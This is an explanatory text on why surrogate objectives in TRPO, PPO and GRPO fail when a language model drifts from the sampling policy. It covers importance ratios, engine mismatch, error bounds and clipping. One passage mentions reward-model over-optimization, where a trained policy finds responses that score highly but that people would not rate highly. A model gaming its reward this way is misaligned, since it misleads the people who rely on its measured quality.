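# Why trust-region surrogate objectives break down in language-model reinforcement learning

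## Sampling, training and the objective that connects them

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces an answer, some procedure scores it, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it after pretraining to bring answers closer to what people prefer and to improve reasoning in areas such as mathematics. Two of the standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), derive from the older trust region policy optimization (TRPO).

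None of the three maximizes the expected score directly. Each maximizes a surrogate objective, a substitute that can be computed from answers produced by an earlier version of the model. The surrogate matches the real objective only while the model stays close to that earlier version, and training can fail badly once the model moves too far from it.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. In the terms of reinforcement learning the model is a policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The situation here is the text so far and the action is the next token. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that has weights $\theta$, the probability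 of a whole response $y$ is a product over its tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A response that the model generates for training is a rollout.

The reward usually arrives once the response is complete, as a single number $R(x,y)$. It may come from a reward model, a second network that developers have trained to predict human judgement. It may also come from a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known one. What developers want to raise is the average reward over prompts and over the model's own responses:

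$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

A raw reward is a poor guide to any single response, because on an easy prompt nearly everything scores well. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy earns on average in that situation, and the remainder is the advantage. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, define the advantage of an action as the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from that state overall. PPO implementations normally estimate the baseline with a separate value network. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network, which is typically about as large as the policy, and used the average reward of a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt:

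$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If two of eight responses to a problem are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token gets the advantage of its whole response, including the tokens in any sensible steps of a wrong answer.

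### One training step

A training step begins in an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which is software built to generate text quickly. The engine holds a copy of the model's weights, samples several responses to each prompt and can return the probability it gave each token. A reward model or checker then scores the responses. A training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, runs the same token sequences through its own copy of the model, recomputes the token probabilities and calculates gradients. After the optimizer updates the weights, they are copied back to the inference engine. Engineers accept having two engines because generation takes a lot of compute and a specialized engine generates text much faster, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain.

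Several weight updates often follow one round of sampling. Engineers split a large batch of rollouts into mini-batches and update on each in turn, so by the second mini-batch the model's weights have already changed since the rollouts were sampled. PPO also makes several passes over the same data. Shao and colleagues, however, made only one update after each round of sampling when they trained their 7-billion-parameter model, drawing 64 responses per question.

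Asynchronous systems further separate sampling from training. In a synchronous pipeline, hardware sits idle until the slowest response in the batch is finished. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes running generation and training at the same time, which raises throughput but means that the trainer learns from rollouts generated with older weights.

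### The importance ratio and the surrogate

The expectation in $J$ runs over responses from the policy that the optimizer is changing. Taken strictly, that would mean throwing away every rollout after one update and sampling again. Importance sampling offers a way round. To average a quantity $f$ over a distribution $p$ when the draws come from $q$, weight each draw by how much likelier it is under $p$:

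$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[f(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right].$$

The identity is exact as long as $q$ gives some probability to everything that $p$ can produce. In language-model training, $p$ is the trained policy $\pi_\theta$, and $q$ is the sampling policy $\mu_{\text{old}}$, the distribution that drew the tokens.

For a whole response the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and long products behave badly. If the trained policy makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% likelier, the product is about 21,000; if it makes each 1% less likely, about 0.00004. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, call the resulting gradient usually intractable because of this range and variance. The common practice is to apply the ratio one token at a time. The importance ratio of the trained policy to the sampling policy at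 token $t$ is

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and the token-level surrogate is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\mu_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A(x,y)\right].$$

(Zheng and colleagues write it with the raw reward $R$. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient alone and reduces its noise.)

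Once sampling is over, the responses, the advantages and the denominators are fixed, and only the numerators change. The optimizer can repeatedly raise $L$ without new samples by making tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely. But $L$ adds up single-token ratios and ignores how changes at different positions compound, so it approximates $J$ only near the sampling policy. Farther away, $L$ still rises as the ratios on tokens with positive advantage rise, regardless of what happens to $J$. Training therefore has to keep the policy inside a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy for the surrogate to be reliable, and this requires a measure of closeness.

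### Total variation and KL divergence

Two measures recur. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or equivalently the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two, with the average taken under the first:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v|p_v-q_v|,\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

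Total variation and KL divergence are both zero when the two distributions match. Total variation never exceeds one, but KL divergence has no upper bound and depends on the order of its arguments.

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qi, Zhou and colleagues discuss a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. If a single other token takes up the rest, going from 0.01 to 0.20, the total variation is ½(0.19 + 0.19) = 0.19. The KL divergence from old to new, with natural logarithms, is 0.99 log(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.20), or about 0.18; from new to old it is about 0.43. The two importance ratios are 0.81 and 20, so a single ratio can suggest a small or a large change, depending on which token the engine drew. Half the mean of $|\rho_t-1|$ under the old distribution equals the total variation, 0.19.

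Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\text{TV}}^2\le\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}$, means that limiting KL divergence also limits total variation. Here, the two sides are 0.036 and 0.09. Algorithm designers can therefore state their guarantees in terms of total variation and enforce them by limiting KL divergence.

### What TRPO, PPO and GRPO do with the ratio

The three original papers write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that collected the data, and the ratio as $r_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Schulman and Levine's group developed TRPO on simulated robots and Atari games, long before anyone ran it on text, but the formula carries over:

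$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\left[r_t(\theta)\hat A_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_t\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right]\le\delta.$$

TRPO maximizes the surrogate and forbids any step whose average KL divergence from the old policy exceeds a budget $\delta$.

Enforcing that constraint takes second-order calculations, which scale poorly to large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a change to the objective:

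$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

PPO takes away the gain from pushing a token's ratio outside a band around one, with $\epsilon=0.2$ as a typical width.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, takes its advantages from the group comparison above, and subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy:

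$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\left\{\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\right)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}\right].$$

The KL terms in GRPO and TRPO are easy to confuse, but they measure distance from different policies. TRPO measures from the policy that produced the current batch, so the reference point changes with every new batch. GRPO measures from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. A small distance from that reference does not imply a small distance from the sampling policy. After a long run, the trained policy may also be far from the reference and still close to the policy that generated the latest rollouts.

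### A learned reward is a different kind of surrogate

The KL penalty toward a reference model addresses a different problem from the breakdown of the surrogate objective. People also call a reward model a surrogate (or a proxy), because it stands in for human judgement. A policy that trains against a reward model for long enough can find responses that score highly but that people would not rate highly. *DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty as the standard way to limit this over-optimization in PPO.

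The training in *DeepSeekMath* used both surrogates. A learned reward model scored the responses, and the clipped objective stood in for the expected value of that score. Either can fail without the other. A perfect optimizer of $J$ would still exploit a flawed reward model, and $L$ can diverge from $J$ even when every response is scored correctly. Over-optimizing a reward model raises the measured reward while real quality falls, whereas a broken surrogate objective can lower the measured reward itself. Mathematics problems with automatically checked answers remove most of the reward-model problem, which makes them convenient for studying failures of the surrogate objective.

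### Three policies behind one ratio

TRPO and PPO assume a single old policy that both draws the data and supplies the denominator. Language-model training has two candidates for that role. Yao and colleagues found that vLLM and FSDP can assign markedly different probabilities to the same token even when both hold identical weights, so the engine that samples and the engine that trains are running slightly different policies. That makes three in all:

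| Policy | Weights | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy, $\mu_{\text{old}}$ | as at sampling | inference |
| The same weights in the training engine, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | as at sampling | training |
| Trained policy, $\pi_\theta$ | current | training |

The middle one lets Zheng and colleagues factor the importance ratio exactly:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{numerical mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

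For example, the inference engine might draw a token with probability 0.50, while the training engine computes 0.48 for it at the same weights. If the trained policy gives the token 0.60 after a few updates, the ratio is 1.20, which is the product of a mismatch factor of 0.96 and a staleness factor of 1.25. The two factors partly cancel here but may compound on other tokens. Numerical mismatch comes from differences in arithmetic and software between the engines, and staleness comes from weight updates since the token was drawn. Zheng and colleagues add that in some asynchronous systems, successive model versions generate parts of the same response, so the weights at sampling differ from one part to the next.

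Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the same split in logarithms, so the factors become terms that add. Separating them requires the training engine's own probabilities at the old weights, which take an extra pass over the data before the first update. Many implementations already make that pass to get the denominator for PPO's clip. The policy in that denominator is the anchor policy, from which the algorithm measures the trust region, and it may differ from the policy that drew the tokens. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, a document for an open-source training library, lists it as a common mistake to put $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the denominator and treat it as the sampler. The calculation then omits the mismatch factor, even though the mismatch is still present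 in the data.

### Effective sample size

Weighting by importance ratios makes some rollouts or tokens count for more than others, and a few large weights can drown out the rest of a batch. Effective sample size expresses the damage as the share of the batch that still counts. The formula in Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a documentation page for another training library, comes down to this for $n$ weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$:

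$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is one when all weights are equal. For four responses with weights 1, 1, 1 and 5, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 28, so the effective sample size is 64/(4 × 28) ≈ 0.57. The batch is equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted responses, and one response supplies five-eighths of the total weight. The measure depends only on how uneven the weights are, so it would also be one if every weight were 5.

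Li, Zhou and Lan treat an effective sample size below one half as dangerous. In their runs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, training on stale rollouts with importance weighting stayed close to training on fresh ones until the effective sample size fell below that level.

### Collapse

Song and colleagues define training collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the mean reward on training rollouts. It can come with little warning in the reward curve. In one run from *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its average reward was 0.84 over the first hundred steps and about 0.80 over each of the next three blocks of a hundred. At step 412 the run met the paper's criterion for collapse, a reward below 0.05 for ten steps in a row, and the average for the last hundred steps was 0.075. In *Asynchronous LLM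 Post-Training* (2026), a larger model, Qwen3-8B, followed a similar course when trained under simulated delays between sampling and training with A-3PO, a method for learning from delayed rollouts. Its reward climbed quickly at first, then fell to near zero around steps 430 to 440.

A falling curve can have several causes, and a surrogate outside its valid region is only one possible cause. But the timing matters to anyone who trains a model on feedback from people or from a checker, because a 300-step pilot would have ended before the collapse in both of these runs. Song and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate sometimes cured the instability and sometimes only postponed it, so a longer stretch of rising reward is weak evidence that a configuration is sound.

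## Why the surrogate is accurate only near the sampling policy

The token-level surrogate $L$ estimates the value of a change at one token as if the sampling policy generated every token before it and will generate every token after it. Training changes the policy at many positions at once, so neither assumption stays true. The resulting error is zero at the sampling policy and at first grows more slowly than the gain from the update, but it can exceed the gain if the policy keeps changing.

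### The performance difference identity

Write $\mu$ for the sampling policy ($\mu_{\text{old}}$ above), $\pi$ for the trained policy, and $s_t$ for the prompt together with the tokens before position $t$. Let $V^\mu(s_t)$ be the average reward when $\mu$ finishes a response that begins with $s_t$. In this notation, the advantage of a token is

$$A^\mu(s_t,y_t)=V^\mu(s_{t+1})-V^\mu(s_t).$$

After the last token, the response is complete, so $V^\mu$ is the reward. GRPO's $\hat A$, a single number for the whole response, is a noisy, rescaled estimate of this quantity.

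Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to compare two policies using the advantages of only one of them. They worked with discounted problems, in which later rewards count for less. A course note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, sets the version with a fixed number of steps as an exercise, and for text it reads

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,y_t)\right].$$

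The proof is a telescoping sum. Along any one response, each $V^\mu(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the next term, so the advantages sum to $R(x,y)-V^\mu(x)$. Averaged over responses from $\pi$, $R(x,y)$ gives $J(\pi)$ and $V^\mu(x)$ gives $J(\mu)$.

The identity is exact however far apart the two policies are. But like $J$ itself, it averages over responses from $\pi$, which the optimizer does not have. Schulman and colleagues got round this by letting the new policy choose each action but taking the situations from the old policy's data. For a language model, that means prefixes from $\mu$ and next tokens from $\pi$:

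$$G(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mu,\;y_t\sim\pi}\left[A^\mu(s_t,y_t)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\mu}\left[R(x,y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\right].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is again the ratio of the trained policy to the sampling policy. If the baseline depends only on the prompt, $G$ differs from $L$ only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. $G$ is more convenient for measuring error because $J(\mu)+G(\pi)$ directly estimates $J(\pi)$.

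Suppose training makes a model open more of its proofs with induction. $G$ still averages over the old policy's rollouts, few of which open that way, so it gives little weight to what the new policy does later in an induction proof. It also scores the induction opening by how well the old policy finished such proofs. If the new policy finishes them better or worse, $G$ omits the combined effect of opening with induction more often and finishing those proofs differently.

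### The terms that the surrogate drops

Zheng and colleagues reach the same approximation from the importance ratio of a whole response. They write each token's ratio as $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$, with $\delta_t$ small, and multiply out:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j+\cdots$$

The token-level surrogate keeps the first two parts and drops every product of two or more deviations. Each dropped product is small when the deviations are small, but there are many of them. A response of 4,096 tokens has 4,096 single terms and about 8.4 million pairs, before counting triples.

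In the earlier example, where each of a response's 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the true ratio is about 21,000, while the approximation $1+\sum_t\delta_t$ gives 11. If each token becomes only 0.01% more likely, the true ratio is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100.

Much of this cancels on average. At any given prefix, $\delta_t$ averages to zero under $\mu$ because the probabilities of both policies sum to one. The products $\delta_i\delta_j$ then average to zero too, so dropping them causes an error only to the extent that they are correlated with the reward. If a coin flip decided the reward, the surrogate would be exact however far the policy had moved from $\mu$, but real rewards usually have some correlation with these products.

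### The exact error

Qi and colleagues collect everything that the surrogate drops into one expression:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=G(\pi)-\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\mu}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\left(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\right)\right].$$

Each term in the sum multiplies how much likelier the token at position $t$ has become by how much less likely the rest of the response has become. If either factor is zero, the term is zero. So the surrogate has no error when the policy changes at only one position, however large that change is.

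At $\pi=\mu$, both factors are zero in every term, so the estimate $J(\mu)+G(\pi)$ equals $J(\pi)$. The gradients also agree there, because a product has zero derivative where both its factors are zero. Away from $\mu$, neither the values nor the gradients are guaranteed to agree. Schulman and colleagues point out that, because of this match at $\mu$, a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true objective, but that the match does not determine how small the step must be.

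The surrogate is guaranteed to agree with the true objective only at the sampling policy as the inference engine ran it. Because of numerical mismatch between the two engines, the training engine's policy differs slightly from that sampling policy even before the first update.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The policy samples each token independently, choosing "A" with probability $p$ and "B" otherwise. The reward is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.5 when $p=0.5$. The sampling policy has $p=0.4$, so its expected reward is 0.48.

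Because this sampler writes B more often than A, an A in either position is more likely to differ from the other token. Each position has a slope of 0.2, and the surrogate adds them:

$$J(\mu)+G(\pi)=0.48+0.4\,(p-0.4).$$

The true objective, written around the same point, is $0.48+0.4(p-0.4)-2(p-0.4)^2$. The last part is the error $\Delta$.

| $p$ | Surrogate estimate | True expected reward | Error |
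|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.480 | 0.080 |
| 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.420 | 0.180 |
| 0.90 | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.500 |

Past $p=0.5$, increasing $p$ lowers the true expected reward, but the surrogate keeps rising with slope 0.4. Past $p=0.6$, the trained policy is worse than the sampling policy. At $p=0.9$, the surrogate estimate is 0.68 and the true expected reward is 0.18. Writing A more often in one position helps, and the surrogate adds that benefit once for each position, but writing A more often in both mostly produces "AA".

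The ratios show the same thing. At $p=0.9$ the ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for an A and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 for a B, so the deviations are +1.25 and −0.83. Every rewarded response contains one of each. The surrogate counts such a response as 1 + 1.25 − 0.83 ≈ 1.42 times as likely as before. Its true ratio is 2.25 × 0.17 ≈ 0.375. The dropped product, 1.25 × (−0.83) ≈ −1.04, is the whole difference, and multiplying it by the 0.48 probability of a rewarded response gives the error of 0.5. (For the unrewarded responses the dropped products add up to +0.5, which is the cancellation described above. But their reward is zero, so they do nothing to offset the error.)

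Drawing fresh samples at $p=0.5$ fixes this, because the new surrogate is flat there and gives the optimizer no gradient to follow. The surrogate built from samples at $p=0.4$ is not flat at that point, so an optimizer that keeps reusing them can move past it. Clipping and KL constraints are meant to keep the policy from moving too far on old samples.

The surrogate can also underestimate the reward. Suppose the policy uses a separate probability at each position, $p$ for the first and $q$ for the second. The surrogate estimate minus the true reward is then $2(p-0.4)(q-0.4)$, which is negative when the two probabilities move in opposite directions from 0.4. A policy that always writes A and then B earns the maximum reward of 1, but the surrogate estimate for it is only 0.52. Maximizing the surrogate without a constraint instead raises both probabilities to one, where the estimate is 0.72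 and the true reward is zero.

### Bounds for discounted problems

Nobody can compute $\Delta$ exactly for a real language model, so theorists have tried to bound it. Kakade and Langford started with an update that mixes a fraction $\alpha$ of a new policy into the old one. If the new policy chooses better actions on average in the states the old policy visits, a small enough $\alpha$ improves the reward, because the gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the error to $\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=1$, the reward can drop a lot.

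The two-token example behaves this way. Mixing in a policy that always writes A gives $p=0.4+0.6\alpha$. The reward rises until $\alpha=1/6$, returns to its starting value at $\alpha=1/3$, and falls to zero at $\alpha=1$.

Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below one, and with $J$ and $G$ now in discounted form,

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\mu)+G(\pi)-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\right)^2.$$

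$A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, and $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation. The right-hand side never exceeds the true objective $J$ and equals it at $\pi=\mu$, so an algorithm that raises the right-hand side at every step cannot lower $J$. Optimization theorists call this scheme minorize–maximize, and *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same argument for its total-variation version of TRPO.

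The theorem requires a large penalty. Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ time steps matter, so $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to about 100 steps and gives a penalty coefficient of 39,600 times $A_{\max}$. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty this large would allow only very small policy updates. TRPO uses its KL budget instead, and applies it to an average over states because a separate constraint for every possible state is impractical. The algorithm used in practice therefore differs from the one in the theorem.

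*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) closed part of that gap with a bound that uses the total variation averaged over the old policy's situations. The paper uses this bound to derive the worst-case loss from one TRPO-style update, which is about 1,400 times the largest expected advantage in any situation when $\gamma=0.99$ and the KL limit is 0.01. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted return cannot exceed 100, so even this guarantee is usually of little practical help.

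### Bounds for text

Language-model training normally has no discounting. At $\gamma=1$ the discounted bound divides by zero, so Qi and colleagues derived two replacements for responses of at most $T$ tokens. With $R_{\max}$ for the largest absolute reward, they are

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\mu)+G(\pi)-2R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\left(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\right)^2,$$

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\mu)+G(\pi)-4R_{\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{TV}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

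Both bounds come from the two factors in $\Delta$. The average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is twice the total variation at that token. The average size of the second factor is twice the total variation between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. Since $T-t$ tokens remain, this total variation is at most $(T-t)D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$. Multiplying the two averages and summing over positions gives the factor $T(T-1)$ in the first bound. For the second bound, Qi and colleagues use only the fact that the total variation over the rest of the response is at most one.

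In the two-token example at $p=0.9$, the total variation is 0.5 at each position. The true error is 0.5, the first bound is 1.0, and the second is 4.0. The first bound is twice the true error at every value of $p$, so it is reasonably tight for very short responses.

The second bound is called the average-divergence form, although the quantity inside it is a sum over the response and normally grows with length. Qi and colleagues prefer it for long responses because it avoids the $T^2$. Its serious limitation is that it cannot guarantee that an update helps, only limit how much the update can hurt. Shifting an amount $D$ of probability at one position changes the expected reward by at most $2R_{\max}D$, so $G(\pi)$ is never more than half of the penalty, and the right-hand side never exceeds $J(\mu)$.

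Both ways of measuring divergence remain in use. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) states its trust region as a limit on the summed total variation, while *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the maximum.

### What happens at 4,096 tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated these guarantees for a typical reasoning response. They assumed a reward between 0 and 1, a response of 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 at any token. That divergence allows a token's probability to shift from 0.500 under the sampler to about 0.493.

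By Pinsker's inequality, the $T(T-1)$ bound becomes $T(T-1)$ times the maximum token KL, which is 1,677. This bound is vacuous, because the surrogate's predicted gain $G(\pi)$ would have to exceed 1,677 to certify an improvement, while the true gain can never exceed 1. With the same maximum token KL, the bound over 100 steps is 0.99, which is why the quadratic growth mattered less for the short control tasks in the earlier literature.

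Li and colleagues then tightened the bound. The error at position $t$ depends on how differently the two policies choose the next token, and on how far the distribution of prefixes has drifted by then. The classical calculation lets the drift grow by the same amount at every token without limit, even though total variation cannot exceed one. Their alternatives limit the drift in better ways:

| Bound | Limit on prefix drift at position $t$ | From KL alone | With total variation measured directly |
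|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $(t-1)\,D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ | 1,677 | 839 |
| Coupling | the same, but at most 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | grows with $\sqrt{t-1}$ | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | one limit from the whole response | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The KL column assumes a KL divergence of 0.01 over the whole response. The last column assumes a maximum total variation of 0.005 per token and 0.05 over the whole response. The best results, 8.2 and 4.1, are hundreds of times smaller than 1,677 but still vacuous. Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses, but this can be true only at smaller divergences than those in their illustration.

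How much smaller follows from the formula for the mixed bound. With $K_{\max}$ for the maximum token KL and $K_{\text{seq}}$ for the KL over the whole response, it is

$$2T\sqrt{K_{\max}K_{\text{seq}}}.$$

Reducing both divergences tenfold, to 0.00001 and 0.001, gives 8,192 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.82. A token with probability 0.500 can then move only to about 0.498. In the earlier example of numerical mismatch, the engines gave one token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48. If a single other token takes up the difference, the KL divergence is about 0.0008, which is 80 times the 0.00001 limit before any weights have changed.

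The calculation also assumes that most tokens diverge far less than the worst one. If every token had the maximum KL of 0.00001, the KL over the response would be 0.041 instead of 0.001, and the best of the KL bounds would be about 3.5. Without any assumption about the whole response, the maximum token KL must be under about 0.000003 for the Pinsker-marginal bound to fall below 1, and under about 0.00000006 for the classical bound to do so.

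An error bound below 1 can also be too loose to be useful. When the reward is between 0 and 1, its expected value can change by at most the total variation between the two distributions over whole responses, which Pinsker's inequality limits to $\sqrt{K_{\text{seq}}/2}$. For a sequence KL of 0.001, this limit is 0.022, so the error bound of 0.82 in the example is about 37 times larger than the limit on the change in reward. For the mixed bound to be smaller than this limit, the maximum token KL must be below $1/(8T^2)$, or about 0.000000007 for 4,096 tokens.

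### What a vacuous bound means for real runs

The bounds of 1,677 and 8.2 limit the surrogate's worst-case error over all policies with the given divergence and all possible rewards, so they do not imply that the reward is likely to fall. At a sequence KL of 0.01, the expected reward can change by at most 0.071 in either direction, whatever the bound on the surrogate's error. The theorem does not establish whether the reward rises or falls.

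Trust-region methods have worked much better in practice than the worst-case bounds guarantee. Achiam and colleagues note that trust-region steps usually improve performance at every update, even though the algorithms only approximate the ones in the theory. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and discarded any response in which a token's KL divergence exceeded 0.05. The run stayed stable and kept improving on AIME25, a set of competition problems. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, training failed. For a 4,096-token response, a maximum of 0.05 by itself guarantees only that the error is below about 2,600, and a maximum of 0.1 guarantees only that it is below about 3,700. Because the reward is between 0 and 1, both bounds are too large to be meaningful, and nobody could have used them to predict which run would work.

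One reason for the gap is the cancellation among the dropped products. An error near the worst case requires the changes at thousands of positions to line up with each other and with the reward. That is easy to arrange with two tokens, but random changes over 4,096 tokens are unlikely to do it. (An optimizer does not make random changes, of course, so this is a reason for some optimism and not a guarantee.)

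The classical bound is also loose because it uses the maximum token KL over every prefix the model could reach. Li and colleagues give the example of a prefix that occurs with probability $p$ and has a token KL of 1, while the two policies agree everywhere else. As $p$ shrinks, the KL over the whole response goes to zero, but the maximum stays at 1. Such a prefix keeps the bound very large even though it hardly affects the reward. No one can verify the maximum from a finite batch of rollouts either, because the batch may not include the worst prefix.

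A vacuous bound also doesn't show that an update is safe. With only two tokens, a surrogate predicted a gain of 0.20 while the reward fell by 0.30, and longer responses have many more pairs of tokens that can interact. Measuring $\Delta$ directly during training would show whether a particular update is safe, but its formula contains the same long products of ratios that made the response-level objective unusable. Engineers therefore limit and monitor quantities they can estimate well, such as single-token ratios and average KL divergence, and run experiments to find which values are safe.

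## Clipping and KL constraints as guards

TRPO and PPO both limit how far the trained policy can move on one batch of samples. TRPO computes a step that fits inside its KL budget. PPO and GRPO leave the step to an ordinary optimizer and rely on the clip to stop large moves from paying, which is much cheaper but puts no firm limit on the size of the move. (Assume for now that the anchor policy is the sampling policy.)

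### TRPO's constrained step

Close to the old weights, a linear function approximates the surrogate well and a quadratic function approximates the KL divergence. Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate and $F$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL. TRPO's problem and its solution are then

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^\top\Delta\theta\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta\le\delta,\qquad \Delta\theta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

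$F$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to store. TRPO instead uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only needs products of $F$ with vectors. Because both approximations can be inaccurate, a line search then shortens the step until the surrogate has improved and the measured KL is within the budget.

Schulman and colleagues limited KL instead of using the theory's very large penalty because they found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably. With a limit of 0.01, simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. Those trained with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward.

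### PPO's penalty and PPO's clip

The PPO paper proposed two replacements for the constraint. One is a penalty with a coefficient that adapts:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\left[r_t(\theta)\hat A_t-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right].$$

After each policy update, the algorithm measures the KL divergence. It doubles $\beta$ if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves $\beta$ if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. A single update can still overshoot the target, because $\beta$ is only adjusted afterwards.

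The other replacement is the clip. The objective takes the smaller of $r_t\hat A_t$ and the same product with the ratio held between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Inside that range, the two are equal and the token contributes its normal gradient. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

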